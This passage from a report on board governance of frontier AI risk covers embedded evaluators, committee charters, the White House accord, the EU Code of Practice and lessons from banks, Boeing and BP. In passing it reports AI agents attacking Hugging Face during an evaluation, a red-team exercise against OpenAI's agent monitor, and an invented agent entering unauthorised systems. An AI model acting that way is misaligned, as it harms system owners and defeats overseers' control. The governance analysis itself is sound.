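- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI and METR had not settled the scope of a second study, on monitoring.
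- Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two also intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators see far less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team may have substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at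 all* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Internal audit would check whether OpenAI follows them.

Apollo won some useful terms from OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something important, readers can at least learn that there is a gap.

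The pilots had barely begun by December 2026, and Apollo's runs into the following spring, so it is too early to judge them by results. A shorter exercise gives some reason for optimism. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR (2026) reported in October that they found several new vulnerabilities.

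The benefit to directors is less clear. Apollo will publish two reports, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee in connection with the programme, so directors may well see the results. But neither company has clearly promised that an evaluator can take a finding to directors when management objects. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a research centre on AI governance, recommends clear escalation mechanisms, continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

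Giving directors the full findings should be easier than publishing them. Companies restrict publication to protect security, trade secrets and users' privacy, but those reasons apply much less to directors, who already have a duty of confidentiality. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo could still tell directors privately about an engineer's unconfirmed doubt, which the board may need to hear.

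### When management controls the expert

The obvious objection to most of these arrangements is that management chooses and pays the expert and decides what the expert sees. Such an expert may only repeat management's view with more authority. That could leave directors worse off than having no expert, because they might mistake what they hear for independent advice.

METR's reviews suggest that the objection is partly right. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. Much of the evidence in such reviews comes from the company. For an earlier one, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's evidence alone. METR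 accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An outside expert can therefore reject management's reasoning, at least if the expert has another source of information. But Anthropic had already released the model, so the review could not have changed the decision to release it.

Other cases show how management's control limits what an expert can do. METR (2026) disclosed that its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Too little time can also limit an expert. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

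Of the three kinds of control, control over information probably does the most damage. Directors can ask who chose and paid an expert and discount the advice accordingly, but they can't allow for a document that neither they nor the expert knows about. A board that wants independent advice should therefore ask every expert to list what they requested and did not get. It should also sign each expert's contract itself and reserve the right to end it.

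Even under a well-drafted contract, an evaluator hired by the directors would have to think about whether management will let it back in next year. No single board can solve this problem. Only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and they need the developers' cooperation to study the next one. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that these organisations' funding was also unsettled, and that two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October attributed their dismissal to their communications with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account.

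## Separate risk and safety committees: powers, members and arguments

When an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw, directors need the time to listen and the authority to respond. A full board also has to discuss accounts, acquisitions and executive pay, and may have half an hour left for AI, so many boards delegate the subject to a committee. A risk committee oversees the risks a company takes, while a safety committee concentrates on physical harm or harm from AI.

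Delaware law allows a board to give a committee of directors nearly all of the board's powers, including the power to stop a product. It also allows a committee that only holds discussions. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of safety committee a company has without reading the committee's charter.

### What each clause of a charter changes

In an invented case, a frontier developer plans to release a model in ten days. The model is an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. In 6 of 400 test runs, it entered systems it had no permission to use. Engineers added a filter that cut this to 1 run in 400, but they cannot explain the behaviour. A competitor will launch a similar model soon, and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

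The outcome depends on whether the committee is advisory and can only make recommendations, or whether the company needs its consent before releasing a major model.

If a committee's scope clause covers only released products, managers have no duty to tell it about a hazard in a model they are still testing. Agents can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A good scope clause therefore covers training, testing and internal use. It also assigns risks that fall under more than one committee. An agent that breaks into computers is also a cybersecurity problem, and if the audit committee oversees cybersecurity, each committee may assume that the other is dealing with it.

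The membership clause should exclude people whose plans the committee reviews. European Union law requires significant banks to have a risk committee made up of directors who have no executive role and know enough to understand the bank's risks. Both conditions suit an AI company. A body's name does not reliably show whether it meets them. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" that consists of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel, all of them managers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores G42 at 50 per cent for reporting risk to senior management and the board. But the passage quoted as evidence mentions only the governance board and the company's executive leadership committee, so it does not show that any director receives the reports.

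The charter should also make it hard to remove a member. A difficult director has little independence if the chief executive can persuade the board to replace them the week before a launch.

An advisory committee differs from an approving committee first in whether a launch has to wait for its meeting. Suppose the advisory committee meets quarterly and its next meeting is five weeks away. Its chair can call an emergency meeting, but the chief executive can still release the model first. If the committee must approve the launch, managers will ask for the meeting themselves because they can't release the model without it. The charter should still require about ten days' notice so that members don't receive 300 pages the night before.

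Both committees ask for the records of the six bad runs and for an hour alone with the engineer who found them. Managers can promise the advisory committee its records by the end of the month and launch in the meantime, but the approving committee can withhold its consent until the records arrive. The approving committee can therefore use its power over the release to enforce its right to see documents and speak to staff. An advisory committee can exercise that right only as far as managers cooperate.

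A separate committee lacks the audit committee's legal right to pay for advisers, so its charter needs a budget clause that grants one. The committee may also need computing time, because outside testers cannot run a frontier model on their own machines. If the testers need two weeks to investigate the six runs, their report will be ready four days after the planned launch date. Only the approving committee could delay the launch until it had the report; the advisory committee would get it too late.

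Suppose a safety committee concludes that the company should delay releasing a model. If the release requires the committee's consent, the committee can block it by withholding that consent. If the committee is only advisory, the chief executive can release the model anyway. The committee's recommendation still has some force if it is in writing and reaches the full board before the launch, because directors who then do nothing have ignored a specific warning.

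Small differences in a charter's wording can decide whether a release goes ahead. If a committee of four splits evenly, the release is delayed if it needs the committee's approval, but goes ahead if the committee has only a right of veto. A charter can also let a committee impose a fixed delay of, say, 30 days, after which the full board decides. Members would probably use this power more readily than an indefinite veto, and 30 days would give the testers time to finish.

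The committee must then report back to the other directors. An advisory committee gets most of its influence from this requirement, so its charter should require the chief executive to explain in writing any decision to reject its advice. A committee with approval power also needs the other directors' support, because the full board can usually override it, rewrite its charter or replace its members. Any halt it orders therefore lasts only as long as most directors accept it.

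A committee with the power to halt launches will sometimes delay a model that would have done no harm, and if it has to approve forty minor updates a year, its members will soon approve them without reading them. The charter should therefore require approval only for models with substantial new capabilities or an unresolved hazard. With that limit, a committee with approval power is a better design for a frontier developer than an advisory one, because managers in a hurry can get around an advisory committee's rights by launching first.

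### Which body should oversee AI risk

A separate committee is one of several options.

| Body | Members | Can it stop a release? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | All directors, usually including the chief executive | Yes | Little time for any one risk |
| Enlarged audit committee | Independent directors, chosen mainly for financial knowledge | Only if the board delegates that power | Accounts have fixed deadlines and take priority |
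| Risk committee | Usually directors with no executive role | Only if the board delegates that power | Harm to outsiders competes with risks to the company |
| Safety committee | Ideally independent directors who understand the hazard | Only if the board delegates that power | Members may have little say over strategy |
| Outside advisory council | Specialists who are not directors | Only if the company agrees to be bound | Depends on the company for information and usually money |

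Giving the audit committee responsibility for AI risk is the easiest choice. At a listed company, the committee already has independent members, money for advisers and private meetings with internal auditors. This is probably enough for a company that mainly buys AI tools. At a frontier developer, the committee would have to fit reviews of dangerous models around quarterly accounts, which have a legal deadline.

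The choice between a risk committee and a safety committee affects which questions directors ask. A risk committee normally considers what the company could lose, including money, customers and lawsuits. A safety committee should also ask who else could get hurt. These concerns often overlap, since an accident that kills customers also harms the company. They can differ when an AI system harms people who have no practical way to sue its maker. A developer could give both jobs to one committee if its charter lists harm to outsiders as a separate concern.

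An outside council can include people who would never join a corporate board, but directors cannot give it their legal authority, so its power has to come from a contract or a public promise by the company. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its content moderation decisions. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two of the board's members (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), argues that such a body must be able to make binding decisions and control its own membership, and that the company must not be able to punish it by withdrawing funds. It also argues that the body should publish its decisions and apply standards the company cannot change for convenience, and that the company should respond publicly even to recommendations it may reject.

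Yoshino and Lemos have a stake in the model they recommend, but these conditions are sensible, and few advisory councils would meet them all. The comparison with AI is weaker on timing, because Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, while a developer that has published a dangerous AI model for anyone to download cannot get it back. A council that reviews decisions after they are made would be too late for the most serious cases.

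### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
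3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal team and the external reviewers, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The fourth layer gives outside findings a route to directors, which the evaluators' pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic had not clearly secured. On a literal reading of this layer, the companies also promised committees with some power over management, because a committee that can only advise cannot ensure that anyone fixes anything.

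However, the signatories did not settle how the committee should operate or what it must do about a serious finding. They also set no standard for an auditor's independence and did not promise to publish audits, National Law Review notes. They named no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

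After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that each company will aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired at the end of December would have only a month to examine anything before that meeting, so the committee may have little to discuss beyond plans.

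The meeting's stated purpose is to review the company's compliance with the accord, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a model is safe to release. The developer in the invented case could have all four layers in place and still launch its agent if the committee accepted the filter as a sufficient fix.

Independence will also be hard to achieve at some of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chair, and he controls most of its shareholder votes. Even a director with no other tie to him or the company needs his support to stay on the board.

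### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. The Code is not binding, but companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance until European standards take effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A company that does not follow the Code must show compliance another way, a pressure that the accord's signatories do not face.

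Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with large-scale risks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. Under Commitment 8, a company divides responsibility for such risks into four jobs:

| Job | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Oversee how the company manages risk | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
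| Manage the risk | Executives who run the work that creates it, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitor the people managing the risk | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Give directors assurance that the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

A company that assigns the jobs this way, as appropriate to the risks of its models, is presumed to have met this part of the Code. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single director. Directors must also monitor whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

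The division of labour is the Code's main strength. It resembles the three lines model and separates the executive who monitors a model's risks from the executives who want to release it. The accord gives less guidance on how to organise the people below the board. But it requires a committee of directors, while the Code also accepts an independent council, which may lack directors' legal powers.

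Neither document expressly requires that the committee be able to stop a release. The Code requires a company to assess a model's risks before putting it on the European market and, if it finds the risks unacceptable, to add safeguards and reassess. But Commitment 8 gives the committee oversight of this process, and a model's risk report needs only the approvals that the company's own procedures require. A company could therefore comply with this part of the Code even if its committee could only advise.

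### The 2023 expert survey

AI governance specialists supported board risk committees well before either document existed. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 safety practices, including a board risk committee, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 51 responded. The committee's mean score was at least about 0.9, close to "somewhat agree" (1), because it was not among the five lowest-scoring practices, whose means ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. At most about 13 per cent of respondents disagreed with it, since it was not among the five practices that drew the most disagreement.

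The whole list was popular, with a mean rating of 1.39 across the 50 practices and only 4.5 per cent of all ratings expressing disagreement. Respondents did not have to choose between practices or consider their cost. They took a median of 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement if they answered every one. The researchers also selected the sample themselves, partly by who was available and willing to take part.

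The survey therefore shows that the idea was uncontroversial among these specialists in 2023, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such committees work. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the list as a whole more strongly (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or universities (1.16), so support for the proposals did not come only from outside the industry.

### Arguments for and against delegation

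The simplest argument for a committee is that it has more time. A board that discusses AI risk for half an hour at each of six meetings a year spends three hours on it, while a committee that meets for two hours every month spends 24. Its members can follow one hazard from meeting to meeting and notice when managers stop mentioning it. But more time does not help if nobody reports the danger, as with the missing bolts at Boeing.

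Critics worry that directors outside the committee will stop paying attention to the risks it handles. Delaware law makes this easier by protecting directors who rely on a committee's report. The problem becomes serious when the committee needs the full board's support. If six of ten directors first hear of a hazard on the day they must choose between the committee and the chief executive, many will back the chief executive, whom they know better.

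A board can reduce this danger by sending the committee's papers to every director, rotating the committee's members every few years and having the full board vote on the hardest release decisions. Directors who had half an hour for the subject were not deeply engaged before, so delegation probably increases the board's overall attention to it, as long as the committee's reports are detailed enough for the other directors to disagree with them.

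A committee can also develop expertise. When it reviews its third model, it can compare the test results with those of the previous two and ask why a test is missing. But expertise does not guarantee caution, as the record of financial experts on bank boards before the 2008 crisis suggests, so the choice of members still matters.

A specialised committee may be isolated from strategy. By the time the agent in the invented case reaches the committee, the full board may have approved a revenue target that depends on the agent's launch and a data centre that depends on that revenue. The committee can block the release, but it had no part in the decisions that made a delay expensive. It should therefore review the launch schedule before the board adopts it. At least one of its members should also help to set executives' pay, because a bonus tied to a launch date can undermine much of the company's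 safety policy.

Supporters add that a committee makes particular directors responsible. When a whole board oversees a risk, each director can assume that a colleague has read the reports on it. A committee's minutes show which three or four directors received a warning and what they did about it.

The same records make it tempting to set up a committee for show. A board with a committee, regular meetings and tidy minutes can readily prove that it has a reporting system, which is most of what the duty of oversight requires, even if the committee never changes a decision. The accord may add to the temptation, since a company can announce a new committee long before outsiders can judge it.

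Three numbers would help show whether a committee is effective: how often it asked for evidence that managers had not offered, how many releases changed after its review, and how often the chief executive or the full board overruled it. Companies could publish these numbers every year without revealing anything about their models. The number of releases blocked is a less useful measure, because a committee that blocks nothing may be useless, or managers may be holding back dangerous models because they expect a refusal.

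## What separate committees achieved in banking, cybersecurity, aircraft making and oil

Until AI companies publish such numbers, the best evidence about committees comes from industries that have used them for years. Researchers have compared losses at banks with and without a committee, and data breaches at listed companies with and without one. In aircraft making and oil, investigators have reconstructed what went wrong in accidents at companies that already had a safety committee. On this evidence, creating a committee does little by itself. Its value seems to depend on who sits on it and whether the company can detect its own dangers.

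### Why a raw comparison misleads

Comparing accident counts at companies with and without a committee can make committees look harmful, because companies doing dangerous work have more reason to form one.

1. There are 200 companies. Half do dangerous work, and 60 per cent of these would have a serious accident within ten years if they had no committee. The other half do safer work, and 20 per cent of them would have one.
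2. A committee reduces any company's chance of an accident by a quarter, to 45 per cent for dangerous work and 15 per cent for safer work.
3. Eighty of the dangerous companies form a committee, but only 20 of the safer ones do.
4. Ten years later, a researcher counts the accidents.

| | With a committee | Without a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | 36 accidents at 80 companies (45%) | 12 accidents at 20 companies (60%) |
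| Safer work | 3 accidents at 20 companies (15%) | 16 accidents at 80 companies (20%) |
| All companies | 39 accidents at 100 companies (39%) | 28 accidents at 100 companies (28%) |

Every company that formed a committee became safer, but someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that committees cause accidents. The upper rows show the committees' real effect because they compare similar companies. To produce those rows, though, researchers need to know how dangerous each company was before it formed a committee. Data on size and industry help, but they don't include what directors knew privately, such as an engineer's warning that led them to form the committee.

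Timing can produce the opposite error. If a company forms a committee after its worst year in a decade, the next year will probably be better whatever the directors do, because such a bad year is partly bad luck. Anyone who simply compared the two years would credit the committee with the improvement. Researchers therefore look for a rule that forced some companies to form a committee, and American banking has had one since 2010.

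### Banks that chose stronger risk controls

The first studies had to compare banks that had chosen to organise their risk management differently. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected data by hand on the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies and built an index of how strong and independent each one's risk function was. Banks that scored well in 2006 had lower downside risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008.

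The pattern also held between 2000 and 2008 after Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance, the chief executive's pay incentives and permanent differences between banks. In a later version covering 1995 to 2010, they found that high-scoring banks had fewer bad loans during the crisis and better returns for shareholders.

The study controls for permanent differences between banks, so the result does not simply reflect some banks having always been careful. But banks can also change. A more cautious new chief executive may strengthen the risk function and cut risky lending in the same year, which would make it look as if the stronger risk function caused the cut. The index also covers the whole risk function, so it can't show what a board committee contributes.

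### Banks that had to form a committee

The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the financial crisis. The law required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee by July 2015. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used the law as a natural experiment in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*. They explain their method in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023).

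The study made two comparisons with data from 2005 to 2018. The first measured how risk changed at banks that came into compliance after the law passed, and subtracted the change at banks that had complied all along. This accounted for the economy and new regulations, which affected both groups. The second compared banks that had to form a committee because they were just above the $10 billion threshold with banks below it that had none.

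The researchers ran 120 versions of these tests, using five measures of risk, including share-price swings, the likelihood of default and bad loans. Risk fell significantly in 3 per cent of the versions, rose significantly in 14 per cent and did not change significantly in the other 83 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent standard, chance alone would produce a significant fall in about 2.5 per cent of tests, so 3 per cent is roughly what one would expect if committees and risk officers did nothing to reduce risk.

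Bank risk did fall after the law passed, according to an earlier version of the study (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the new committees. Banks also paid more attention to risk in those years, but this had nothing to do with the requirement to have a committee or a risk officer, according to *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a summary from Drexel LeBow, the business school where one of the researchers works.

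This is the strongest evidence available on board risk committees, but it has weaknesses. In the first comparison, the law also set out what existing committees had to oversee. If those committees improved too, subtracting their results would hide part of the benefit. The second comparison included banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, and the largest of these are very different businesses from the smallest.

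A more basic objection is that a bank forced to form a committee may have had little need for one.

### Why the reason for forming a committee matters

In *Why do Bank Boards have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) tried to explain which banks benefit from a risk committee. They argue that an audit committee can judge a simple lender from its accounts. A bank that trades complicated products also needs forecasts of its possible losses, and accounting rules don't cover how to produce them. A risk committee has the time to check whether these forecasts are reliable. They also point out that the committee can be valuable without reducing risk, because a bank that trusts its measurements may reasonably decide to take more risk.

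The final version of their paper, which a finance journal published in 2026, follows listed American banks from 2003 to 2018. Banks that already had a committee in 2006 tended to be larger and more complex than the others, with less capital to absorb losses. This is an example of the selection problem, since banks with more reason to worry about losses were more likely to form committees.

Of the 61 banks in the sample with more than $10 billion in assets in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. Those 24 banks did no better in the crisis than the others on share-price swings, extreme losses, bad loans or returns to shareholders, and their return on assets was lower. This test used only 77 observations, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

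Among banks that formed a committee during the study period, those that did so in 2010 or later, presumably because of the law, did not become less risky. Those that did so earlier had smaller losses on their worst trading days, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Among these early adopters, banks whose committees had more members with risk expertise also had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. Raising the share of experts from none to half went with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25 per cent of assets. That would be a large effect, since bad loans averaged 0.5 per cent of assets at banks with committees in 2006.

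The apparent benefit of expertise may not be real, because a bank that sets up a committee voluntarily and puts experts on it was probably careful to begin with. The definition of expertise is also broad enough to include anyone with an MBA. At banks that formed a committee after the law, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses and higher profits, which fits the earlier evidence that financial experts on bank boards can favour more risk.

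Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The chairs described active work, and nearly all dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, in person and by telephone. None of those whose committees existed because the law required them wanted to return risk oversight to the audit committee. But the committees spent, on average, 54 per cent of their meeting time on regulatory matters. The chairs rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. The low figure could mean that managers brought good proposals or that committees rarely challenged them, and chairs are poorly placed to judge which.

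A bank can have a risk committee and a chief risk officer and still suffer a large loss. JPMorgan Chase had both when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out. One loss proves little about committees in general, since the bank might have lost more without one.

Overall, the banking studies support having strong risk staff over creating a new committee. Results were good at banks with an independent risk function, a risk officer who reported to the board, or a committee that the bank chose to create and staffed with experts, but poor where banks created committees to comply with a rule.

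### Why companies with technology committees report more breaches

Some boards have a technology committee, which oversees the company's computer systems and often their security. Only about 10 per cent of public companies have one, according to Harrast and Swaney's *What is the role of the board-level technology committee?* (2019).

Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found that companies with a board-level technology committee reported more security breaches than companies without one (*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*). A larger dataset covers 70,606 company-years between 2004 and 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. In it, most of the arrangements expected to reduce breaches, including specialist committees and directors with technical backgrounds, were also associated with more breaches.

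Companies may form technology committees because they have been breached, which is likelier than the committees causing breaches. According to *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*, a summary from the American Accounting Association, companies that have suffered a breach are more likely to write technology oversight into their audit committee's charter. If they form technology committees for the same reason, these committees will be concentrated among companies that attackers already find attractive or easy to enter.

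The other explanation is better detection, since a company can report only the breaches it notices. Suppose hackers enter a company's network ten times a year and its staff notice three. The board then forms a committee, which pays for better monitoring and stronger defences. The next year hackers get in eight times and the staff notice six, so reported breaches double even though the company is safer.

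Xu, Liu and Li (2023) found in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* that companies with a technology committee identified breaches faster than those without, which offers some support for this explanation. A committee should speed up detection, and detection speed is more informative than a count of breaches. But they left the selection problem for later work, since companies that care about security may both detect breaches faster and have a committee.

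Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking when each breach happened and who found it. If companies form committees after trouble, breaches should cluster in the years just before a committee starts work. If committees improve detection, a growing share of breaches should be found by the company's own staff rather than revealed by customers, police or the hackers.

Investors seem to view the committees favourably. Higgs and colleagues found that share prices fell less after an external attack if the company had a technology committee. But the price reaction reflects what shareholders believe about the company's ability to respond, so a committee created for show could reassure them just as well.

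### Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee

There are no comparable statistics on safety committees and physical accidents, but official investigations describe in detail what Boeing and BP failed to notice. Boeing created its Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the second crash of a 737 MAX, and a later settlement with shareholders required the company to have one. The committee was meant to let independent directors regularly oversee the safety of the company's aircraft.

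Boeing's board committee had existed for more than four years when the door plug blew off in January 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, concluded that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also examined Boeing's safety management system, which is supposed to find hazards before they cause accidents. According to the NTSB's summary of its findings, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), this system was inadequate for the two years before the blowout and did not proactively identify risks.

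The committee met regularly during those two years. It could discuss the hazards that Boeing's system found, but it had no routine way to learn about the ones the system missed. More frequent meetings would not have solved this, but the directors could have asked how Boeing would find out if workers removed a part and left no record, and then sent someone to the factory to check the answer.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the problems with Boeing's process for removing parts as "repetitive and systemic", and criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for failing to make sure Boeing fixed them. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA. However, the probable cause the NTSB identified concerned the factory, and it did not say that Boeing's board committee had ignored a warning.

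Seven weeks after the blowout, a panel of outside experts that Congress had ordered in 2020 published a wider review of Boeing's safety culture. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and workers, some of whom doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. Safety procedures and training also changed so often that they confused employees. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the agency accepted them all.

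These findings show that several years with a safety committee had not been enough to repair Boeing's safety culture. The committee may still have prevented some dangerous mistakes, since nobody knows how many Boeing would have made without it. A culture that took decades to form may also need more than four years to change.

### BP's safety committee before Macondo

BP had more warning. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Claims Journal (2007) reported that the chairwoman of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, said BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and information about process safety. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. BP had concentrated instead on personal safety, which means preventing injuries such as falls.

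An independent panel chaired by James Baker reached a similar conclusion in January 2007. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the Baker panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. BP's board had monitored safety using information from management and had not made sure that management's system was effective.

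The CSB recommended that BP appoint a non-executive director with professional experience of refineries and process safety, and put that person on the board's safety committee. BP chose other measures:

- It hired an outside expert to advise the board on process safety for five years.
- It created a high-level committee inside the company to manage operational risk.
- It expanded the role and authority of the board's Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee.
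- It gave that committee quarterly reports of safety indicators.

So BP had a committee with more authority than before, an expert adviser and regular data. But in 2009 federal inspectors returned to the Texas City refinery and found 439 wilful violations of safety rules. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing a huge oil spill.

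On the day of the blowout, no independent director of BP had a background in refineries and process safety, and no independent member of the safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling. The CSB argues that such a committee could rely entirely on a company employee to point out what its reports left out. It raises this as a legitimate question and does not claim that an expert director would have prevented the blowout.

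The case also shows how hard it is for a board to choose the right expert, because preventing the next accident may require different knowledge from the last. The CSB had asked for someone who knew refineries, and the next disaster happened at an offshore well. A refinery specialist would still have understood how large accidents develop, but perhaps not which well measurements should cause alarm.

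BP's safety statistics made the problem worse. Its 2009 annual report showed that the recordable injury rate had fallen from 0.43 to 0.34 in a year, and that major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen 90 per cent since 2005. Minor injuries and explosions have different causes, so a company can reduce the number of sprained ankles every year while the chance of an explosion rises. The CSB lists better indicators for a drilling company, such as how often oil or gas enters a well unexpectedly, how quickly crews respond, and how many inspections are overdue. These can worsen before anyone is hurt, so directors would have time to act.

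Transocean, which owned the rig, also had a safety committee on its board. It met once in 2010, the year 11 people died on one of the company's rigs, while the audit committee met 17 times. Transocean's 2009 bonus formula gave financial results a weight of 70 per cent and safety 20 per cent, with safety measured mostly by injuries and dropped objects. Such measures allowed the company to describe 2010 as its best year for safety and pay bonuses for it. The board's compensation committee had set the safety targets, so the safety committee did not control how the company defined safety. By 2014 Transocean had raised the weight of safety to 30 per cent and based it on events that could lead to a major accident.

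After Macondo, the CSB advised boards in *Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives* to have at least one director with relevant education and experience in process safety. It also recommended a director who champions the subject at every meeting, monthly briefings, site visits and early-warning indicators. The advice is sensible, but the CSB based it on accidents and existing guidance and did not test whether boards that follow it have fewer disasters. Its Macondo report cites the energy company Scottish Power as an example of good practice, because managers and directors there review process safety data every month at each level from the plant to the board. One successful company that investigators already knew about is also weak evidence that these reviews prevent disasters.

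Evidence about BP's directors is thin for a disaster of this size. A presidential commission wrote 306 pages on Macondo with "barely a word" about the role of the board and senior management, according to Harvard Business Review's *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball*. The CSB filled part of the gap, but it relied heavily on what BP and Transocean had told their shareholders, and annual reports do not show what directors asked in private.

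Boeing and BP are also hard to learn from because investigators study companies that had disasters and rarely examine a committee that prevented one. These cases can show how a safety committee fails, but not how often.

### What carries over to AI companies

Banks have other advantages over AI developers besides their long records of losses. They measure bad loans and capital in similar ways, so a director can compare one bank with another. Supervisors inspect banks, read the minutes of their risk committees and meet the chairs. Even so, compulsory committees had no measurable effect on bank risk.

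That is a reason for modest expectations at AI companies, but it does not prove that committees would fail there. A bank's risk committee adds one more check to those of supervisors. A frontier AI developer may have no supervisor with comparable access, so a committee could make more difference there as the first independent group to examine the company's test results. The banking studies also mainly measured losses to shareholders and lenders, not harm to outsiders.

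The difference between chosen and compulsory committees probably carries over to AI companies, because it depends on motives rather than on anything specific to banking. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to have a board committee after public pressure and with a deadline for its first meeting, so their committees may be more like those that banks formed because of Dodd-Frank. The banks' experience with regulatory work is a particular warning for these companies, because a committee that spends half its time checking compliance with the accord will have less time for dangers that the accord does not mention.

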